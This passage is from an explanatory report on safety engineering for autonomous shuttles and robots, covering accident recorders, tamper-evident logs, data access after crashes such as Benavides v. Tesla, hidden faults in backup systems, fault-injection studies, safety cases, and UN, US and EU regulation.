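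In the discussion afterwards, the team recognised that a row of zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed. The investigators were right that the robot had lost power, since the team had cut it deliberately, but the evidence was less conclusive than they first thought. The team recommended a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is powered up and working. The shuttle's recorder should log its own health separately from the vehicle's, and mark a missing value as missing instead of writing zero.

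The investigators also struggled to interpret the muscle and control data. They wanted an expert on exoskeletons and a tool to plot or play back the log. They thought reading the log before the interviews would have helped them ask better questions, but warned that a log can be persuasive even though it records only part of what happened. One exercise with two investigators on a single day cannot show whether it is better to read the log before or after the interviews. A real inquiry could let some members interview witnesses before seeing the data, then hold a second round of interviews using the log.

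### When replaying the data doesn't explain the decision

The Tempe log was informative because Uber's software worked in stages. It classified an object, predicted its path and then planned the car's movement, and engineers could log the result of each stage. An end-to-end system uses a single AI model to turn sensor data into driving decisions, and may not produce a list of objects.

In October 2026, Japan asked the UN working group to consider whether such systems need their own requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of its paper, Japan recognised that these systems can respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps. It was concerned that it is hard to see how they reach decisions, to reproduce their behaviour and to find the root cause of an accident.

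If investigators feed the recorded images back into the same model, it may not produce the same output. Its decision may depend on an internal memory of earlier images, which the recorder did not save. An image that arrived late in the vehicle may arrive on time in the laboratory. The arithmetic can also differ, because computers round numbers and the order of additions can therefore change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Processors that perform many additions in parallel may change their order from one run to the next. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change the decision when the model is near the threshold between braking and driving on.

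Engineers can remove most of the obstacles to replaying a model's computation exactly after an accident. The recorder can save the model's internal memory every few seconds, along with each input's arrival time and any random numbers used. The maker can keep every released version of the model and a setting that makes the processor always add numbers in the same order. Storing the versions costs little because the maker needs only one copy of each for the whole fleet.

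An exact replay reproduces the model's mistake but doesn't explain it. To find a cause, investigators can change the recording and run the model on it again. If the model brakes after they remove the bicycle from the woman's side, or turn night into day, they have learned something about what caused the error. They should try many such changes, because the editing itself may cause the model to make errors.

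Designers can also train the model to output a list of objects or a written explanation alongside its driving commands. These outputs would help, but they may not reflect what determined the command. A model could correctly list a pedestrian and still plan a path that would hit her. The separate runtime monitor can provide more dependable evidence because it applies rules that people can read. If the recorder stores the distance the monitor measured and the distance it required, investigators can at least establish why this last safeguard did or didn't act.

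The maker should also keep a record of the training data. The root cause of a failure may be that the training data contained very few examples of people pushing bicycles at night, which investigators could not learn from the vehicle's data.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Good data are also useless if investigators can't get them. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The driver was reaching for a dropped phone.

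Within minutes of the crash, the car sent a package of data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. The victims' lawyers spent years asking for the data, which Tesla said it could not find. A specialist working for the lawyers eventually recovered evidence of the package from the car's computer, and Tesla located the data on its own server. Tesla admitted handling the matter clumsily but denied hiding anything. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the company one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

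Whatever the reason for the delay, the system's design had left Tesla with the only readily accessible copy of the data. Sending data to a server protects them from fire, but the vehicle should also keep the original locked until the accident authority or a court releases it. The vehicle should also produce a receipt listing what it saved, when, and where it sent each copy. If the operator and the police receive this receipt automatically, they will know the file exists even if the company overlooks it for years.

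### Making changes visible

Investigators must also be able to tell whether anyone has altered the data. The ethical black box adds to each record a checksum, a short number calculated from the record's contents. This detects accidental damage, but the draft specifies a non-cryptographic method, so someone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum. UN Regulation No. 157 requires "adequate protection against manipulation" but doesn't prescribe a method.

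A hash chain gives stronger protection. A cryptographic hash function H turns any data into a short fingerprint, and nobody can practically find different data with the same fingerprint. The recorder calculates the fingerprint of each new record together with the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ).

If someone changes record 500, its fingerprint and all the later ones change. An insider who controls the recorder could still rewrite the entire chain. To guard against this, a protected chip in the recorder can sign the latest fingerprint once a minute with a secret key, and the shuttle can send the result to an independent body. Anyone who later rewrites the chain will produce fingerprints that don't match those the body received. A 32-byte fingerprint and a 64-byte signature every minute from each of 1,000 shuttles come to about 63 megabytes in an eleven-hour day, which is a trivial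 amount of data. The independent body learns nothing about the passengers, because it can't recover the records from the fingerprints.

This method reveals changes and deletions, but it can't restore lost data or show that a record was accurate when the shuttle made it. If a faulty sensor reports a clear road, the chain will preserve the error. A dishonest supplier could also program the recorder to discard embarrassing data before they enter the chain, so an independent laboratory should compare the recorder's output with its own measurements during acceptance tests.

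After an accident, staff should avoid restarting the shuttle because doing so could overwrite data. An investigator should copy the memory without writing to it, calculate a digital fingerprint of the copy in front of witnesses, and seal the original. Both sides in a dispute can then work on identical copies.

### Who may read the record

Investigators of the Tempe accident got the data, and a playback the NTSB requested, because Uber cooperated. Cruise's incomplete account of its San Francisco accident shows the danger of relying on an operator to explain its own recording.

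The UN rules make investigators somewhat less dependent on the manufacturer. Regulation No. 157 requires the log to be readable through the car's standard diagnostic port, even without the vehicle's main power, and the manufacturer must provide instructions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the newer guidance for Regulation No. 185 calls for an interface that follows a publicly available standard. The specifier should demand the same for the images and object lists, including the meaning of every code, because investigators who can open a file but can't interpret its codes still depend on the supplier.

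The European Transport Safety Council's opinion article *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* objects that European reports on system failures and near-collisions go to national authorities but stay closed to independent researchers and the public. It contrasts this with the United States, where investigators publish their findings. Publishing the European reports would let operators learn from each other's near misses. Companies have some legitimate secrets, but a regulator could remove them and still publish what happened.

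Privacy law limits what the operator may keep and share. Fourteen seconds of images can show the faces of passers-by, and a month of positions can reveal where a passenger lives. Where national law requires it, Regulation No. 157 lets a reader retrieve crash data without the date or the vehicle's identity, with each occurrence timed only relative to the trigger. Data in this form suits research, but an accident investigator needs the full record. The shuttle should therefore encrypt the full record and let the accident authority unlock it without the supplier's help. Staff who study routine events can use a copy with blurred faces.

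### Learning from accidents and assigning blame

Investigators and courts want the same data for different purposes. The NTSB looks for causes and does not assign blame, and US law bars its reports from civil suits for damages. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party agreed in 2022 that the DSSAD was mainly for monitoring safety and identifying when the automation was in control, with liability a possible secondary use. But the main legal question is often who was in control. Chen and Hynd point out that in Britain, a record that the automation was driving would make the company behind it liable instead of the person in the driver's seat.

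The pilots' objection to longer cockpit recordings applies equally to the fleet's remote staff and technicians, whose voluntary reports and recorded conversations deserve protection. The objection is much weaker for brake commands and object lists, because the risk of a lawsuit does not change how software behaves. Withholding this data from victims would mainly protect the company.

However, the company might respond by recording less. A court can penalise a party for destroying evidence, but it can do little about data that nobody recorded. Regulators should therefore set a minimum list of data to record and a minimum time to keep it, so that no supplier gains a legal advantage from a poor recorder.

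Part of that minimum will become a legal requirement for industrial robots and other machines in the EU on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, begins to apply. A machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its safety-related software, whether legitimate or not. Its control system must allow a log of these interventions and of new safety software versions to be kept for five years after each upload. If software performs a safety function, the machine must also record data on the software's safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. A robot that runs 4,000 hours in that year and records 10 kilobytes a second would need 144 gigabytes to store this decision data.

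The regulation will apply to a warehouse robot but not to the shuttles, which fall under vehicle approval law. The manufacturer must keep the five-year and one-year logs available, but only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. This provision gives injured workers and the warehouse's safety team no right to read them. A warehouse that buys such robots should have the contract specify its right of access, the data format and a duty to preserve the data after an injury.

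## Testing the backups and judging the safety case

A right to read the recorder is of little use if the recorder failed unnoticed months before the accident. Backup brakes and spare network links can also develop latent faults, so a buyer can't count on a backup that nobody has tested recently.

### How long a dead backup stays hidden

Suppose a backup fails at a rate λ and the operator tests it every T hours. A fault is equally likely to occur at any moment between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for T/2 hours. About λT faults occur per interval, so the backup is unavailable for a fraction

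λT × (T/2) / T = λT/2

of the time, as long as λT is small. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses the same formula. The figure is an average. The risk is lowest just after a test and climbs to λT just before the next one.

A vehicle might have a primary brake computer that fails once in 10,000 hours and a backup that fails once in 100,000. The vehicle loses both if the primary fails when the backup has already failed, which happens at a rate of 10⁻⁴ × λT/2 per hour, where λ is the backup's hourly failure rate and T is the number of hours between tests of the backup.

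| Hours between tests | Backup unavailable | Loss of both, per hour | Losses a year in the shuttle fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.2 |
| 24 | 0.012% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.05 |

If the specifier allows 10⁻⁷ losses per hour, the longest acceptable test interval is 200 hours, or about 18 days of shuttle service, so testing every 1,000 hours is not enough. The FAA limit of one in a thousand on latent faults is stricter and shortens the interval to 100 hours.

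The shuttle's limit for computing failures is far stricter, at 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. To meet it with these two computers, the operator would have to test the backup every 48 minutes. The designer therefore needs better computers, continuous monitoring, or both. In its guidance, the FAA calls periodic checks undesirable where reliable monitoring is practical. It also treats the loss of a warning as a separate failure condition, because a failed warning light is another latent fault.

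All of this assumes that the test finds every fault. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call that assumption "overly optimistic" for many applications, because a realistic test may be impractical or dangerous. In an invented example from HSE, a safety valve that gets a full test every four years is unavailable 3.2% of the time. Adding a partial test every three months cuts this to 1.5%. But even an hourly partial test could not reduce it below 1.4%, because the faults it misses remain until the next full test.

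The same thing can happen to the brake computer. Suppose the 24-hour test finds 90% of its faults, and the rest stay hidden until a yearly inspection after 4,000 hours. The backup is then unavailable 0.21% of the time, and the vehicle loses both computers at a rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, twice the limit. Nearly all of this risk comes from the 10% of faults that the frequent test misses. Gently applying the shuttle's brakes in the depot would show that the backup responds but not that it can build full pressure, so some tests have to be hard stops.

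### Breaking things on purpose

A test of a healthy backup doesn't show whether the vehicle will switch to it in time. Engineers find out by fault injection, which means causing faults deliberately and measuring what happens. They can do it in three settings:

| Setting | Faults to inject | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Missing, late or false sensor data, corrupted commands | Thousands of faults in dangerous traffic | Simulated computers may not fail like real ones |
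| Bench, with the real computers driving in a simulated world | Flipped bits, power cuts, unplugged cables, flooded networks | Real timing and real restarts | Traffic and sensor data are still artificial |
| Closed road | Covered lenses, shifted sensors, one brake unit switched off | Real sensors, tyres and brakes | Few runs, and only faults that testers can cause safely |

The main measurement is time. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) adapts three intervals from the car standard ISO 26262: the time to detect a fault, the time from detection until the system is under control, and the time before the fault can cause a failure. The first two must add up to less than the third. If a steering fault makes the shuttle drift sideways at 1 metre per second and the next lane is half a metre away, the vehicle has half a second to detect the fault and regain control.

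*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) reports such measurements for a robot controller with two computing nodes. The controller detected a hung AI processor in 2 milliseconds, a drop in supply voltage in 38 and a lost heartbeat signal in 52. A sensor fault took 2,010 milliseconds to detect, because the designers had set a two-second threshold to filter out noise. That delay may be acceptable for a slow robot, but the drifting shuttle would be two metres off course by then. After a severe fault, a node took about 40 seconds to restart while the other kept working. According to the paper, safety is never compromised during the restart, but this is true only if the second node doesn't also fail in that time.

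Choosing faults at random is a poor way to find the dangerous ones. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested driving software from Nvidia and Baidu in simulation. They injected 5,000 random faults over several weeks, and none caused a safety hazard. The software recalculates its commands many times a second, so a wrong value rarely lasts, and the car usually has more room around it than it needs.

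The team then built a probabilistic model of how an error spreads through the software to the vehicle's motion, and used it to look for faults that would make the stopping distance longer than the clear distance. Testing all 98,400 candidate faults would have taken 615 days, but the model narrowed them to 561 in less than four hours. Of these, 460 caused a hazard when injected, all in 68 of the 7,200 scenes. In one of them, another vehicle cut in and reduced the car's margin from 20 metres to 2, and a false throttle command at that instant caused a crash. The comparison with random trials somewhat overstates the search's advantage, because those trials included single flipped bits, which are milder than the corrupted outputs the search targeted. Still, a supplier who reports thousands of random faults without an accident has shown very little about what a fault would do at the most dangerous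 moments.

Sensor faults last longer than flipped bits and do more harm. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, injected 16 kinds of camera fault and 8 kinds of laser-sensor fault into Baidu's Apollo software. They ran each scenario with and without the fault and counted only violations that the fault had caused, including collisions, blocked traffic and trips that never reached their destination. The table shows some of the averages:

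| Fault | Scenarios with violations, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Mist on the camera lens | 0.2 |
| Tilted camera | 0.6 |
| Overexposed camera | 28.1 |
| Broken camera lens | 34.2 |
| Laser sensor losing beams | 60.8 |
| Tilted laser sensor | 95 |

A search algorithm adjusted each fault to do as much harm as possible, so these results are not accident probabilities. But they show that the redundancy worked mostly in one direction. The laser sensor compensated for a tilted camera, but when the laser sensor was tilted, it kept reporting objects in the wrong place and the camera could not correct for this. When a colour shift gave the camera image a yellow tint, the software mistook yellow traffic lights for green.

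Tian and colleagues repeated some of the violations with a real vehicle, using paper over the lens, a strong torch, and cardboard boxes in place of other road users. On average, 60% of the violations recurred with a partly covered lens, 80% with a displaced laser sensor and 92% with strong light on both sensors. Simulation therefore predicted the road results fairly well, but it overstated the effects of the camera faults. The road tests could not show whether simulation had missed other violations, because the team repeated only cases that had already gone wrong in simulation.

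The effect of a fault depends heavily on the manoeuvre. In bench tests reported in *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026), a vehicle whose computer lost 10% of its camera images still completed 94% of its runs when following another car and 89% in sharp bends, but only 55% when overtaking. A supplier who injects faults only while the vehicle follows another car will therefore make it look more fault-tolerant than it is. Flipped bits did the most damage in the control software, the stage closest to the wheels.

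Yuan and Kurdahi trained a language model to write such tests, and estimate that it cuts the preparation for each kind of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes. The bench runs take as long as before, so the total time for a campaign of 1,000 runs falls only from 440 hours to 203. The manoeuvres ranked in the same order with the generated tests, but overtaking had a success rate of 62% instead of 55%, so the tests are better for finding weak spots than for estimating success rates.

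A specifier also needs to know how many faults testers must inject. If each of the shuttle's three computers fails once in a million hours, the budget of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ allows the design to mishandle only one such fault in 7,500. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need to inject about 22,500 faults without a miss. At 12 minutes a run, this would take one bench about six months. The mix of injected faults would also have to match the mix in service, which nobody knows precisely before the fleet has run.

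### Rehearsing the human part

People are part of the backup too, and aviation has long tested them in evacuation drills. The maker of a large airliner must show that everyone can leave within 90 seconds through half the exits. In 2006, Airbus got 873 people out of an A380 in 78 seconds.

For the shuttle, the operator could invite 30 people who have never ridden in one, warn them that an exercise may take place, and play a smoke alarm during the trip. If all 30 find the stop button within ten seconds, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of similar passengers would. The group should include people who use wheelchairs or can't see well. Technicians and control staff need regular practice in moving a shuttle by hand, including drills with an unannounced false obstacle warning or dead radio.

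A fleet outage also needs a live exercise. Late one evening, the operator could cut the link to 100 shuttles without passengers, count how many stop in a lane and time how long the staff take to restart them all. If none stops in a lane, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 30 shuttles in the whole fleet. The result is also weak evidence about rush hour, when the refuges may be full. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures to the UN rules, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The city should insist on rehearsals whether or not the proposal is adopted, because a recovery plan needs testing like any other backup.

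The recorder can be part of every drill. Afterwards, someone outside the supplier should reconstruct the exercise from the recording alone, then compare the result with video and witness accounts. In the staged exoskeleton accident, the recorder failed to store the muscle signals, and a trial readout would have found that beforehand. The formula for hidden faults also applies to recorders. If a recorder fails once in 50,000 hours and the operator reads it once a year, it is out of order 4% of the time, so about 40 of the 1,000 shuttles would be running without a working recorder at any given time. Monthly readouts would reduce that to three or four.

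### Building a safety case and attacking it

Judging whether a system is safe requires a safety case to connect the test results. UL 4600, the American safety standard for autonomous products, defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment (quoted in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024).

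The safety case starts with a claim, such as that the shuttle will lose its brakes less than once in a billion hours. The argument might be that two brake units fail independently and that tests find hidden faults quickly. The evidence would include failure records, fault-injection results and test logs. A reviewer can challenge all three. The failure records may come from a vehicle that brakes less often. The two units may share a cable. The claim may be too narrow because it leaves out unintended braking.

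UL 4600 lists many topics for the writer of a safety case to consider but sets few thresholds. For perception, manufacturers must at least report how often the system misses objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which examined a draft of the standard. The standard doesn't say how to run the tests. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that the writer of the safety case also decides what "safe" means.

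In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska apply the standard to an autonomous train as a thought experiment. European rail standards offer no way to certify software that has learned from examples, so their design uses such software only for perception and leaves braking and movement authority to conventional software. Each perception task has two channels with separate sensors, one using a neural network and the other using conventional image processing or light sensors. If both detect an obstacle but disagree on its distance, the train uses the shorter distance. Haxthausen and colleagues conclude that freight trains, metros and trams of this design could be certified. They exclude high-speed trains because the evidence for obstacle detection only covers speeds up to 120 km/h.

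The study by Haxthausen and colleagues is careful, but it treats the two channels as independent because their methods differ, and so multiplies their failure probabilities. The experiments with separately written programs give good reason to doubt this independence. If each channel misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle once in a million. If 5% of the misses have a shared cause, such as an object that looks like its background, the train misses about 51 in a million. The design also raises an alarm only after the channels have contradicted each other for some time, and at 120 km/h the train travels 33 metres during each second of waiting. The study leaves out the module that replaces the driver's sense of the train's condition, because it is unclear how good that module would have to be, and does not calculate the residual risk.

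Later work has taken up part of this. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) quantifies the risk in obstacle detection on driverless freight trains. But *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023), which develops a runtime check for recognising railway signs, describes full certification under UL 4600 as "currently out of reach".

The best-known objection to safety cases is that people who set out to show that a system is safe will find evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, who ran the N-version experiment with John Knight, makes this objection and argues that engineers should look for ways the system is unsafe. The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 supports her argument. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. It had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review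 found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left about 40% of the hazards open.

Defenders can answer that any method suffers from this bias, since engineers also choose which tests to run, and that outsiders can at least see the assumptions in a written argument. This answer is good only if outsiders actually challenge the argument. The shuttle's buyer should therefore pay a separate team to argue that the vehicle is unsafe, give it access to the test benches, and publish its objections alongside the supplier's replies.

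Such a team could begin with these questions:

| Subject | Question | Convincing evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | Which faults does each backup's test miss? | A list with failure rates | A claim of full coverage |
| Tolerance | What if a second fault arrives during a restart? | Injected pairs of faults | Single faults only |
| Tolerance | What if a sensor is wrong but still working? | Results for shifted and false data | A count of sensors |
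| Override | Can a stranger stop the vehicle? | Timed drills with uncoached people | A demonstration by staff |
| Override | Which protections remain in manual mode? | Trials with false alarms and a dead radio | A written procedure |
| Override | How many vehicles can one cause stop? | A live outage exercise, including the restart | Average staff workload |
| Recording | Can an outsider explain a drill from the data? | A blind readout | The supplier's own playback |
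| Recording | How long can a dead recorder go unnoticed? | Health alerts and frequent readouts | A yearly inspection |
| The whole case | What result would take the fleet off the road? | Limits agreed before service starts | A case that nobody updates |

### What regulators require

The UN's rules for automated driving centre on the safety case. Its forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, backed two parallel texts in June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185, still in its objection period, is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

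Both rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained this in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A manufacturer must run an audited safety management system for the vehicle's whole life, test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible. It must then demonstrate in the safety case that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and keep reporting on the vehicle after launch. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the driving requirements in the draft global text are qualitative. For example, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision".

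It is unsettled how strictly authorities will read such phrases. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes explanations and examples for each requirement, including tests to confirm the manufacturer's results. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October the European Commission listed the suitability of safety cases and the generation of evidence among the matters needing more work. China has said its national rule will build on the global draft but add more detailed provisions.

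The United States supported the UN texts, but they don't change American law by themselves. Federal vehicle standards have to be specific and objective, which a safety case is not, and Sidley considered it almost certain that the US would not copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, sought public comment on the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment*, partly to learn how the draft might affect domestic action. It has since listed the safety case as a possible chapter of its voluntary guidance. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would replace state rules with a clearer federal framework.

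The EU's AI Act covers the same three functions as the shuttle's specification. For high-risk AI systems, Article 12 requires automatic logs, Article 14 requires that people can oversee and stop the system, and Article 15 requires robustness against errors and faults, for instance through backups. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that these duties have been postponed until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

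Even then, the Act's requirements will hardly apply to the shuttle. Vehicles remain under type-approval law, and the Act only obliges the European Commission to take its requirements into account when writing new vehicle rules. An AI system that a city uses as a safety component in managing road traffic can fall under the Act directly. The shuttle itself must satisfy the Commission's regulation on driverless vehicles, which combines a review of the manufacturer's safety concept with physical tests.

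### Arguments or fixed tests

A fixed test is the same for every supplier, a small authority can run it, and a supplier cannot overturn a failed result by arguing. But it covers only situations its designers thought of, and a manufacturer can tailor its machine to the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and reduced their pollution only while it lasted. It would also take an impractical number of test drives to confirm a death rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

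A safety case can address an unusual design and hazards particular to one city. Its quality depends on the people who write and review it, and an authority with few specialists may approve a long document that it can't seriously challenge. Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX relied on an assumption about pilots that reviewers accepted. A single fixed test that simulated a failed sensor and every resulting alarm could have exposed that assumption.

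Regulators should therefore use fixed tests wherever the right result is clear. The shuttle must stop when someone presses the button, brake with one unit dead, stay still with a dummy underneath, and produce a readable record after a power cut. An authority can check all of this in a few days. The safety case should cover what these tests can't, including rare combinations of faults and the behaviour of learned software in unfamiliar scenes. The authority should also inject some of the faults described in the safety case, without telling the supplier which ones.
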